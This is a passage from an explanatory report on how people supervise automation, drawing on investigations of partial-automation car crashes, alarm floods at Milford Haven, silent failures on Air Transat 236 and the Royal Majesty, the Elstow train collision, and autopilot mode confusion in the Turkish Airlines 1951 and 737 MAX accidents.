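Both drivers were also the main protection against a known weakness of the car. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told investigators that at long range the sensors are more likely to misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and that needless braking endangers the traffic behind. The separate emergency braking system acts only when the sensors detect a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds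 before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5.

Ford said it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. The owner's manual has general warnings, but none that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. A driver could cover thousands of miles without finding out, because stopped cars in fast lanes are rare. The car would seem more reliable than it was, so even a driver who used experience to decide how often to look would look too seldom.

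### What the driver monitor missed

A *driver monitoring system* is meant to catch this kind of inattention. Ford's used a camera to estimate where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for five straight seconds, it gave a warning, usually a message with a chime. If the driver still didn't look back, the alerts became more urgent, and eventually the car braked.

But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count, so a driver could in principle look at the screen for 4.8 of every five seconds without triggering a warning. In San Antonio, the system classified the driver as attentive throughout the final five seconds.

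The Philadelphia driver's case showed a different weakness. Investigators had a person with matching posture sit in another Mach-E and hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it captures the eyes but nothing between the wheel and the windscreen. Whenever the person looked at the phone, the system recorded them as looking through the windscreen. When they looked at a point just below the windscreen, it correctly classified their gaze as off the road.

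The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors in new cars add up short glances away over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and time their alerts to keep drivers from looking away for long. It also asked the US road safety regulator to require such monitors in all new cars with partial automation. Europe already has stricter tests. To earn a top rating from the European New Car Assessment Programme, a monitor must warn after three seconds of looking away, or after ten seconds in total within any 30. The driver must then look at the road for two seconds to reset the count.

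The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact, so a system built to the European standard would probably have given more warnings. It is less clear that they would have helped, because Ford's system sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact and the driver looked away again after each one. The NTSB credits Ford for monitoring gaze, since some earlier systems measured only whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly.

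### Gaze and workload under partial automation

Two crashes can't show how drivers usually behave. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared partial automation with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. About half the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. The table gives the differences in standardised units, in which 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A positive number means the measure was higher under automation.

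| Measure | Independent samples | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 17 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone | 10 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

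The result for gaze is the most solid. It did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it, though they did find signs for workload and side tasks. The overall increase in side tasks comes mainly from three simulator samples. In much of the road research, an experimenter sat in the car, which may have discouraged people from picking up a phone.

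Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored when the car takes over and look around to keep themselves occupied. Their workload result gives this little support, because drivers had about as much mental work under automation as when they drove themselves. The result fits better with the idea that watching the automation also takes mental work.

Moray and Inagaki's objection also applies here. If a car steers well, looking at the road somewhat less may be reasonable, and an average difference in gaze can't show whether drivers looked too little. The NTSB cites two more worrying findings. Drivers did considerably more side tasks with a newer system that could steer for longer without a break than with an older one from the same manufacturer. In a survey, owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers believed that side activities were safer with the system on than in manual driving.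 That belief is hard to defend, because such cars may not brake for a stationary vehicle.

### Ways to keep a supervisor engaged

Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted the advice in influential research on human supervision into six areas:

- avoiding the supervisory role altogether
- reducing how long or where people have to supervise
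- changing how the role feels to the supervisor
- shaping behaviour through rewards, training and selection
- supporting the supervisor's thinking
- making use of the surroundings and the task

About 70 per cent or more of the studies gave advice in each of the last two areas. Roughly half suggested reducing the role or shaping behaviour, fewer than 20 per cent suggested changing how the role feels, and fewer than 5 per cent suggested avoiding the role. These figures show how often researchers recommend each approach, which may have little to do with how well it works.

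The vigilance research is the best argument against having people monitor automation that seldom fails. For carmakers, avoiding that role would mean skipping partial automation, giving up any safety benefit it offers, and leaving the driver in control until they could build a car that handles its own failures.

*Reducing the role* is less drastic. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on mapped motorways, and the NTSB praises this restriction because it doesn't rely on drivers to obey a manual. Some adaptive automation returns the task to the person from time to time. This may also help, but it gives the person more changes of control to keep track of. In a ten-minute recording that ended shortly before the San Antonio crash, the car switched several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise.

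Carmakers can *change how the role feels* by letting the driver and the automation steer together. The NTSB cites research in which shared steering kept drivers more engaged but held the lane less precisely. BlueCruise permits small steering corrections, though neither driver was making any before the crashes. Cabrall and colleagues sum up this approach as "do it without drivers having to know about it". This can be dangerous, because drivers who don't know how much the car is doing can't judge what they would have to do if it stopped.

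Driver monitors penalise inattention. In Tesla's system of around 2017, if a driver ignored a request to hold the wheel, automatic steering switched off after about half a minute and stayed off for the rest of the trip. But people may learn to satisfy the sensor without watching the road. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests whether monitors register a weight attached to the steering wheel as a hand. Training with real failures has better support, from the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues. Selecting people who are less prone to complacency might suit an airline, but a carmaker can't choose its customers, and the complacency questionnaire seems too imprecise to select people with.

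To support the driver's thinking, a car could show what its sensors have detected and explain what it will not respond to. Ford could at least have told owners about the 65 mph threshold. But drivers have to look at a display to use it. In Vasta and Biondi's analysis, glances at the instrument panel increased more under automation (0.66) than glances at other places off the road (0.40).

The last area, *using the surroundings*, would have been relevant in Philadelphia, where BlueCruise treated the roadworks like any other stretch of motorway. The NTSB suggests that such systems could lower their maximum speed at roadworks. To do so, they need accurate information about the road. The Ford's stored map still gave the limit as 55 mph, although its camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs.

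Limits on speed and place have an advantage over displays and warnings because they work even if the driver isn't paying attention. At 45 mph, the stopped car in Philadelphia would have been in view for nearly eight seconds instead of about five, and the collision systems would have been more likely to warn the driver or soften the impact. The NTSB also wants federal guidelines to tie the maximum speed of partial automation to what a system can handle. A cap of just under 65 mph would have kept both Fords at speeds where the cruise control can brake for stationary vehicles, though at night its sensors might still have missed them.

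## Alarms and failures that give no warning

An alarm lets a supervisor do other work until a measurement crosses a set limit. This avoids hours of uneventful watching, which people do badly, but it works only if the alarm sounds when something fails and the supervisor acts on it.

### Setting the threshold

A pump with a failing bearing usually vibrates more than a sound one, but the readings overlap, because a sound pump occasionally vibrates strongly and a failing one may run smoothly for a while. If engineers set the alarm limit low, they will catch nearly every failure but get many false alarms. Raising the limit reduces the false alarms, but more failures will be missed. Only a better sensor or a better analysis of its readings can reduce both errors at once.

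The proportion of alarms that are real also depends on how rare failures are. Suppose a failure is present in 0.1 per cent of checks, and the alarm catches 95 per cent of failures but sounds in 2 per cent of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, the alarm will catch 95 of the 100 failures. The other 99,900 checks will produce 1,998 false alarms. So only 95 of 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, are real. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman, Peter Hancock and Olu Olofinboba made the same point about collision warnings in cars, where real emergencies are also rare.

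The table shows what happens if the engineers move the limit but keep the same sensor, assuming that healthy and failing readings follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Alarm limit | Failures caught out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73 | 100 | 42% |
| Middle | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Low | 99 | about 8,500 | 1.2% |

The best limit depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If *p* is the probability of a failure given the current reading, the alarm should sound when *p* times the harm from a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from a false alarm. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, it should sound whenever the chance of a failure is above about one in 1,000. With this ratio, the errors in the table do as much harm as 27,100 false alarms with the high limit, about 7,000 with the middle one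 and about 9,500 with the low one. The middle limit is the best of the three, even though more than 19 in 20 of its alarms are false.

That calculation assumes that the operator responds to the thousandth false alarm as promptly as to the first.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, distinguished two ways in which people depend on an alarm. *Compliance* means acting when it sounds, and *reliance* means staying relaxed and getting on with other work while it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

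Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found roughly this pattern in 2006 among participants who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with the help of an alarm. When the alarm tended to miss failures, participants watched the gauges more closely and did worse at their other tasks. When it tended to go off falsely, they responded to it less readily.

A year later, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley tested whether the two reactions are independent. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and damaged overall performance more. This is probably because people notice a false alarm at once but may never learn of a miss. After enough false alarms, they may stop trusting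 the aid altogether and check the gauges even when it is silent.

People may also respond to only some alarms. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about 90 per cent of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If operators did this with the pump alarm, they would answer 4.5 per cent of its alarms, and the alarm and operator together would catch about four failures in 100. With the high limit, they would catch about 31. The less sensitive alarm would then be much better, although the earlier calculation ranked it last. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the alarm reliabilities used in the experiment, and an operator who can quickly check an alarm against other readings does not need to limit responses in this way.

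Air traffic controllers can make such checks, and they seem to cope better. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths, and found that 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic for themselves, so they didn't have to judge an alert only by how reliable earlier ones had been.

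In a 2007 review of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability is below about 70 per cent. Performance depended more on the aid's reliability when people were busy, probably because busy people rely on even a poor aid to free attention for other tasks.

This figure is a poor minimum standard for alarms in actual use. In laboratory studies, failures are common enough for the percentage of correct outputs to be a useful measure. But the pump fails so rarely that its alarm is right in 98 per cent of checks even though nearly all its alarms are false, and a disconnected alarm would be right in 99.9 per cent. When failures are rare, a designer needs to know the share of alarms that are genuine and the share of failures that the alarm misses.

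Graded warnings can make the choice of threshold less critical. Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed them in 1988 as *likelihood alarms*. A moderately suspicious reading might change a colour on the screen, and only a very suspicious one would set off a siren. The operator can then investigate weak evidence when there is time, without treating it as an emergency.

### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

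A large plant has thousands of alarms, and a single fault can set off hundreds of them.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut most of them down but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which investigated, found that a valve at the outlet of one of the cracker's vessels was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel until it overfilled and vented into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A drum that removes liquid from that gas also overfilled, and the liquid broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

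In the last 10.7 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, work out what it means and act on it in that time. Priorities didn't help, because the plant's designers had given a high priority to 87 per cent of its 2,040 alarms, including many that only conveyed information.

The operators didn't notice that liquid was entering the vessel but none was leaving. Their screens had no overview of the unit that would have made this easy to see, and they dealt with symptoms as they appeared. HSE recommended that operators learn to do a simple mass balance, comparing what enters a vessel with what leaves it, whenever a level or flow behaves oddly. This check would have worked despite the false valve reading because it doesn't depend on any single instrument.

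In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. EEMUA considered an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, and 20 to 100 are hard to cope with. Operators will probably abandon the alarm system if there are more than 100, and Milford Haven had more than 200. A later US standard defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

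These limits are based mainly on industrial experience and judgement, so they are more useful for identifying a bad alarm system than for showing that a system is good. An operator could receive five alarms in ten minutes and still not get the one that matters.

The limits are also hard to meet by adjusting alarms one at a time. If each of 2,040 alarms sounded just once every ten days, operators would still receive about 204 a day, which is more than one every ten minutes (144 a day). Engineers therefore have to remove alarms as well as tune them. The usual test for keeping an alarm is whether the operator has to act when it sounds. Engineers can also suppress alarms that follow predictably from another event. When a pump stops, a low-flow alarm downstream adds no information. But if the suppression logic is wrong, it can hide an alarm the operator needs without any warning that it has done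 so.

### Faults that a controller compensates for

A *silent failure* is a failure that triggers no warning. The shut valve at Milford Haven was a silent failure because the screen showed it as open. Later experiments with partly automated cars test how drivers cope when the steering assistance stops working without a message. In plants and aircraft, a fault can also stay hidden because the automation is working well.

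Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a fixed level. Users draw off 10 litres a minute, and the inlet valve can supply up to 20. A leak starts, and every ten minutes it grows by 1 litre a minute. The controller opens the valve further to match, so the level stays constant. After 100 minutes the leak has reached 10 litres a minute and the valve is fully open. From then on the level falls, and it falls faster as the leak grows.

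An alarm on the water level would have stayed silent for 100 minutes. An alarm set to sound when inflow and the amount drawn off differed by 2 litres a minute would have gone off after 20 minutes. The information was always in the controller's effort rather than in the level it controlled. Similarly, the China Airlines autopilot held the aircraft's attitude after the engine failure, while the turned control wheel showed how much correction it was applying. If an operator switches off such a controller, the disturbance it was holding back appears all at once.

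On 24 August 2001, Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus A330 with 306 people aboard, was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon when a fuel line on its right engine cracked. Mechanics had fitted mismatched parts during an engine change a few days earlier, and the line had rubbed against a hydraulic pipe. The aircraft had no warning specifically for a fuel leak. It displayed a message about a fuel imbalance only when the difference between the tanks in the two wings reached about three tonnes.

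While the right wing was losing fuel, an automatic system that kept the aircraft in trim pumped fuel forward from a tank in the tail. This routine transfer replaced part of what the right wing had lost and so delayed the fuel imbalance message. According to the Portuguese investigators, the message came almost an hour after the leak began. The pilots had seen strange oil readings on the right engine half an hour before the message, but had no obvious reason to connect them with fuel.

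The message reported a fuel imbalance, which was a symptom of the leak, and the usual remedy made the fuel loss worse. The pilots opened a valve that let the left tanks feed the right engine, so fuel from the left wing drained through the leak too. The written checklist warned against doing this if there might be a leak, but the pilots carried out the procedure from memory. Both engines eventually stopped. The crew glided for about 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone survived.

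The pilots share responsibility for the late diagnosis, because the total fuel on board was also displayed and was falling much too fast. A direct comparison of fuel quantities would have been more useful to them than an imbalance message. If the fuel remaining plus the fuel burned is much less than the fuel at takeoff, some has leaked. A computer can perform this check, another mass balance, continuously.

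### A fallback mode that lasted 34 hours

Many automated systems switch to a simpler method when they lose an input. This is good engineering as long as somebody knows about the switch.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people aboard. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its heading, its speed and its last known position. That method cannot account for sideways drift from wind and current. The receiver gave a series of chirps lasting about a second and then showed the letters "DR" in small type. It kept supplying positions in the usual format.

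The autopilot steered by those positions for more than 34 hours. The wind and current carried the ship about 17 miles off course, and on the evening of 10 June it ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost the owner about $7 million.

Several safeguards could have exposed the fault, but each had a gap, as the NTSB explained in its 1997 report:

- The receiver marked its positions as invalid in the data it sent, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check that mark.
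- The autopilot compared the GPS position with an estimate of its own and would have sounded an alarm if they disagreed. But its own estimate was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, so the two agreed while both were wrong.
- The officers plotted the position every hour, using the GPS receiver they were meant to be checking. The ship had a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, that would have shown the error.
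- An alarm on the depth sounder could have warned of shallow water, but the crew had left it set to zero metres.

As the ship neared the coast, one officer saw a buoy on the radar that marked a wreck and mistook it for the one the ship was due to pass. Another officer did not see the next expected buoy but told the captain that he had. These were serious lapses, but they came after a day and a half in which every plotted position had looked right. The officers expected the ship to be on course, so ambiguous evidence seemed to confirm that it was.

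The chirp met the formal requirement for a warning, but it sounded for only a second, and the loss it signaled continued until the grounding. A warning about a lasting loss should stay conspicuous until somebody acknowledges it, and some sign of the loss should remain afterwards. The ship also needed a source for cross-checks that could not fail in the same way as the first, because two numbers that depend on the same compass and speed log provide only one piece of evidence about drift.

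### The train collision at Elstow

A collision in England in June 2026 involved a false warning on one train and a warning on another that did not lead the driver to brake in time. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) published its first findings that month and an interim report on 1 October.

Both trains had Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS). As a train approaches a signal, AWS sounds a bell or chime in the cab if the signal is green, and a horn if it is yellow (caution) or red (danger). The driver has to press a button within a few seconds of the horn or the brakes come on automatically. Afterwards, a black-and-yellow disc reminds the driver of the warning. Because the horn is the same for yellow and red, and pressing the button cancels the automatic braking in either case, an acknowledged warning doesn't show that the driver recognised a red signal.

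On 19 June, a train from Nottingham to London made an unexpected emergency stop south of Bedford. Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026), which covers RAIB's first findings, attributes the stop to a fault in the train's AWS. Turner's *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* (2026), citing the October report, adds that the system had sounded a warning although the signal was green. In the following weeks, another train of the same new type, class 810, received a false warning at the same signal. This makes a chance defect in one train less likely and suggests a problem with the class, the track equipment or how they work together.

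Up to this point, the false alarm had kept the train that received it safe. The signal behind the stationary train turned red to protect it, as camera footage from the second train confirmed. But the second train, from Corby to London, passed the red signal at about 58 mph (93 km/h) and was still accelerating, according to RAIB's summary, reproduced in Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow*. The driver first braked about ten seconds before the collision, at about 76 mph (122 km/h), and hit the stationary train at about 50 mph (80 km/h). The driver died, and more than 160 of the estimated 257 people on the two trains were injured.

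In June, RAIB could not yet say what indication the second driver had received from the AWS. According to Turner, the October report established that the driver acknowledged a warning and that the train kept accelerating until the stationary train came into view. Turner says the warning came after the red signal, although AWS normally sounds just before one.

RAIB has not explained why the train passed the signal. The driver may have missed the signal, misread it or taken the horn for a caution, and the published facts do not show which. Hutchinson (2026), in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*, describes "a sequence of missed warnings, unrecognised alarms", but this description leaves the cause open. There is no published evidence that false warnings had made this driver less inclined to respond to real ones.

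It is also unclear whether the second train's equipment worked properly. Turner describes that train as a class 810 too, but East Midlands Railway's Corby services normally use an older type, class 360. If it was a class 360, the false warnings on class 810 trains are weak evidence about the equipment in the second driver's cab.

Britain has another system that does not depend on the driver's response. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) can apply the emergency brakes when a train passes a red signal. In Morning Star's *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train*, the drivers' union Aslef says that this signal did not have TPWS and that the system would have prevented the accident. (The 76 mph in the headline was the speed when the driver braked, as the October figures make clear.)

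RAIB has not endorsed that claim, but its figures support it. The second train passed the signal at 58 mph, accelerated to 76 mph, then slowed to 50 mph in ten seconds. The slowing took about 280 metres, and the acceleration would have taken more than 200 metres even at a rate few trains could manage. Braking from 58 mph at the same rate as it later slowed, the train would have stopped in about 290 metres, considerably less than the distance it had. Unless the rails were unusually slippery, automatic braking at the signal should have stopped it short of the stationary train.

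## Working out what the machine is doing

A supervisor who hears a warning knows that something is wrong, but often not what the automation is doing about it. The right response usually depends on which mode the machine is in, what its target is, what information it is using and what it will do next. The chemical tank's operator would need to know whether the controller is heating the tank or holding its temperature, what temperature it is set to reach, which thermometer it reads and whether it is about to open the steam valve again.

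### Mode confusion and automation surprise

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to commands and events. Airliners have many modes. The crew select some, and the automation changes others by itself. *Mode confusion* means believing that the automation is in one mode when it is in another.

In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. One knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on a push button. Inagaki (2005) explains in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that the pilot had not selected the angle mode correctly, so the autopilot descended at 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses about 880 feet a minute. The crew noticed nothing until the very end, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

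Other A320 crews had already made similar mistakes. According to Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), one aircraft almost landed three miles short at Gatwick in 1988 because it was in vertical speed mode instead of following the three-degree path its crew had programmed. In 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set a descent of 3,000 feet a minute instead of 3.0 degrees, but caught the error.

An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor expected. Inagaki's example is a 1994 test flight at Toulouse, in which an Airbus A330 was to level off at 2,000 feet. The autopilot calculated its path to that height while both engines were running and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute. The crew then reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure, and at the same moment the autopilot changed to a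 mode for capturing the target height. The aircraft could now climb at only 2,000 feet a minute, but the autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the original climb. That mode had no limit on the nose angle, which reached 31.6 degrees. The pilots saw that something was wrong but couldn't tell what the autopilot was doing, and the captain disconnected it too late.

A surprise at least gives the crew a reason to investigate, but if the machine's behaviour looks plausible, as it did at Strasbourg, mode confusion can last until the crash.

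### Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with complex machines, investigated why experienced pilots had such trouble. They first collected pilots' accounts of surprises and watched crews in training. In a study published in 1994, they used these cases to design a simulated flight for 20 airline pilots trained on the Boeing 737-300. During the flight, they tested whether the pilots knew what the flight management system was doing and could predict what it would do next.

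The pilots could operate the system in ordinary situations, but many had gaps in their understanding that showed up in unusual or urgent ones. For example, most did not handle the automatic throttle correctly when they had to abandon a takeoff at low speed. The throttle could push the engines back towards takeoff power unless they disconnected it.

In a second simulator study, published in 2000, 18 pilots flew the more heavily automated A320. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, but more of the difficulty came from actions the automation started by itself, which pilots corrected late or not at all.

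Both scenarios deliberately included situations likely to cause trouble, so the studies can't show how often such trouble occurs on ordinary flights. Incident reports are a poor guide too. Gawron cites a 1996 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that found that lack of mode awareness was a factor in only 6 per cent of reports. The reviewers suggested that this figure might be low because pilots can't report confusion they don't notice.

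Woods and Sarter described the automation behind these problems as strong, silent and difficult to direct. *Strong* automation has the authority to make large changes by itself. *Silent* automation gives people little sign of what it is doing or about to do. Automation is *difficult to direct* if people cannot easily change its behaviour without switching it off. The autopilot that masked an engine failure on a China Airlines flight in 1985 was strong and silent.

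Pilots can know which mode the automation is in and still have difficulty directing it, as happened on another China Airlines flight, an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994. A pilot had accidentally selected the go-around mode, which abandons the landing and climbs. According to Inagaki, the pilot knew the autopilot was in this mode but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. The pilot pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot trimmed it up, and the aircraft stalled.

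### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing radio signals reflected from the ground. During the approach, the left one read −8 feet. The automatic throttle used the left altimeter unless that altimeter registered a fault, and it had not. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat with the right autopilot, which got the correct height from the right altimeter.

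Just before touchdown, the throttle normally enters a mode called "retard flare" and reduces the engines to idle. It does this when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are beyond 12.5 degrees, the throttle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. The false height satisfied the first condition. When the crew selected a descent from 2,000 feet in the vertical speed mode, the throttle closed as if for landing. The autopilot later raised the nose to follow the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads to the runway, and the aircraft slowed.

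| Seconds before the stall warning | Height | What the automation did | What the crew could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 85 | 2,000 feet | Throttle reduced the engines to idle | "RETARD" on both main displays |
| 61 | 1,300 feet | Autopilot joined the glide path | Speed starting to fall from 169 knots |
| 24 | 750 feet | Autopilot held the glide path by raising the nose | Speed dropping below the selected 144 knots |
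| Less than 24 | Below 750 feet | Autopilot raised the nose further | Speed display flashing from 126 knots, nose far too high |
| 0 | 460 feet | Stall warning system activated | Control columns shaking, speed 107 knots |

The early signs were easy to misread. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft onto its approach close to the runway without first sending it lower, so it had to join the glide path from above. This meant losing height and speed together, so the pilots would have expected idle thrust. The speed became clear evidence of a fault only when it fell below 144 knots. Over the next 24 seconds, the captain and first officer were finishing a late landing checklist, and the third pilot, who was there to watch for errors, was dealing with messages to and from the cabin crew. The airline's rules required the pilots to abandon the landing if they weren't ready by 1,000 feet.

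The crew knew about the faulty altimeter. Its false readings had been setting off landing-gear warnings since the plane was above 8,000 feet, and the third pilot mentioned the failure just over a minute before the stall warning. But the crew didn't know that the throttle depended on that altimeter, and their manuals didn't explain the connection. In 2004 Boeing had told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or throttle for an approach if an altimeter had failed before departure, but it gave pilots no such instruction for a failure in flight.

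Also in 2004, Boeing reviewed two cases in which the throttle entered its landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. The same aircraft had similar trouble on each of the two days before the crash, and four more cases came to the Board's attention afterwards. All of these crews switched off the throttle and landed safely. In the four later cases, the aircraft was in a stable approach on the glide path, where idle thrust is easier to recognise as wrong. Some of the later crews may also have read Boeing's notice about the accident. Boeing's assumption that pilots had enough warning was therefore reasonable for an ordinary approach, but not for one in which the fault looked like what the crew wanted.

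When the stall warning began, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still in its landing mode and pulled them back. The pilots applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning, too late to recover.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Unlike the pilots at Amsterdam, who could at least see the word "RETARD", the pilots in the first 737 MAX crash had no display for MCAS, the system that pushed their aircraft's nose down. Their manuals and training didn't mention it either. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, describes the crash.

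The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between wing and airflow. Boeing added MCAS partly so that the MAX would feel enough like earlier models that pilots wouldn't need simulator training. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle reading was high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used one flight computer at a time, which read only the angle sensor on its own side.

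Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns. But if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Boeing had assumed that the pilot would have fully undone the first movement by then.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a recently fitted left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. Messages then appeared because the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer called out a fault light for the system that adjusts how heavy the controls feel.

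When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS acted for the first time and lowered the nose for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps again, and extending them disabled MCAS, although the crew had no way of knowing this. About two and a half minutes later the flaps were fully up again, and the cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the change. Over about the next five minutes, MCAS acted 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up.

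The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning the constant trimming. In the next 48 seconds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. Even pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force (about 47 kilograms) could not compensate. The aircraft dived into the sea, and all 189 people aboard died.

### Why the crew did not recognise the failure

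In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, because the flight path would change and the trim wheels beside their seats would turn. It also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that they would respond within three seconds. Pilots had a memorised procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which included moving two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor.

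The tests behind these assumptions were much easier to handle than the accident. Boeing's pilots experienced the stabiliser movement in a simulator, but without the faulty sensor reading that would have caused it or the other warnings that reading would have triggered. They tested a movement of 0.6 degrees, the original maximum, which Boeing later raised to 2.5 degrees at low speed. They discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, again assuming that pilots would fully correct each movement.

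On Lion Air 610, the warnings suggested an airspeed problem. The captain asked for the "Airspeed Unreliable" checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding. The procedure the crew were following could not have led them to the cause. One step was to compare the airspeed readings once the aircraft was in trim and steady, but MCAS kept the aircraft from reaching that state. The two readings also differed by only about 15 knots, and the checklist treated a reading as unreliable only if it was more than 20 knots out.

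The fault also didn't behave much like a runaway, since the movement stopped whenever the captain used the trim switches, then began again. Pilots were used to seeing the trim wheels turn by themselves after takeoff, because the automatic Speed Trim System often moves the stabiliser then. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also blocked any nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active. The captain pulled back within two seconds of the first activation, faster than Boeing had assumed, but the stabiliser kept moving.

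A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and the captain used the cutout switches. The captain later reported that the Speed Trim System was running in the wrong direction. The crew had stopped MCAS without knowing it existed. They did not report the stall warning or their use of the switches, which left the next crew less prepared.

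Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. By then Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin about the runaway stabiliser procedure. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. The crew identified the right procedure and used the cutout switches, but still lost control. They couldn't trim by hand because at that speed the air pressed too hard on the stabiliser. Electric trim came back on before the crash, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

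Boeing then changed the MCAS logic. According to van Paassen and colleagues, MCAS now acts only if the two angle sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once per high-angle event. Boeing also limited the stabiliser movement so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column. A sensor error like the one on Lion Air 610 would now keep MCAS from acting.

### What displays, alerts and limits can do

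Inagaki wants an interface to show why the automation is doing what it does, as well as the targets and limits on Mumaw's list. At Amsterdam, the display showed the mode, "RETARD", but not the reason for it. If it had also shown that the throttle was using a height of −8 feet, the crew could have connected the throttle's behaviour with the altimeter they already distrusted.

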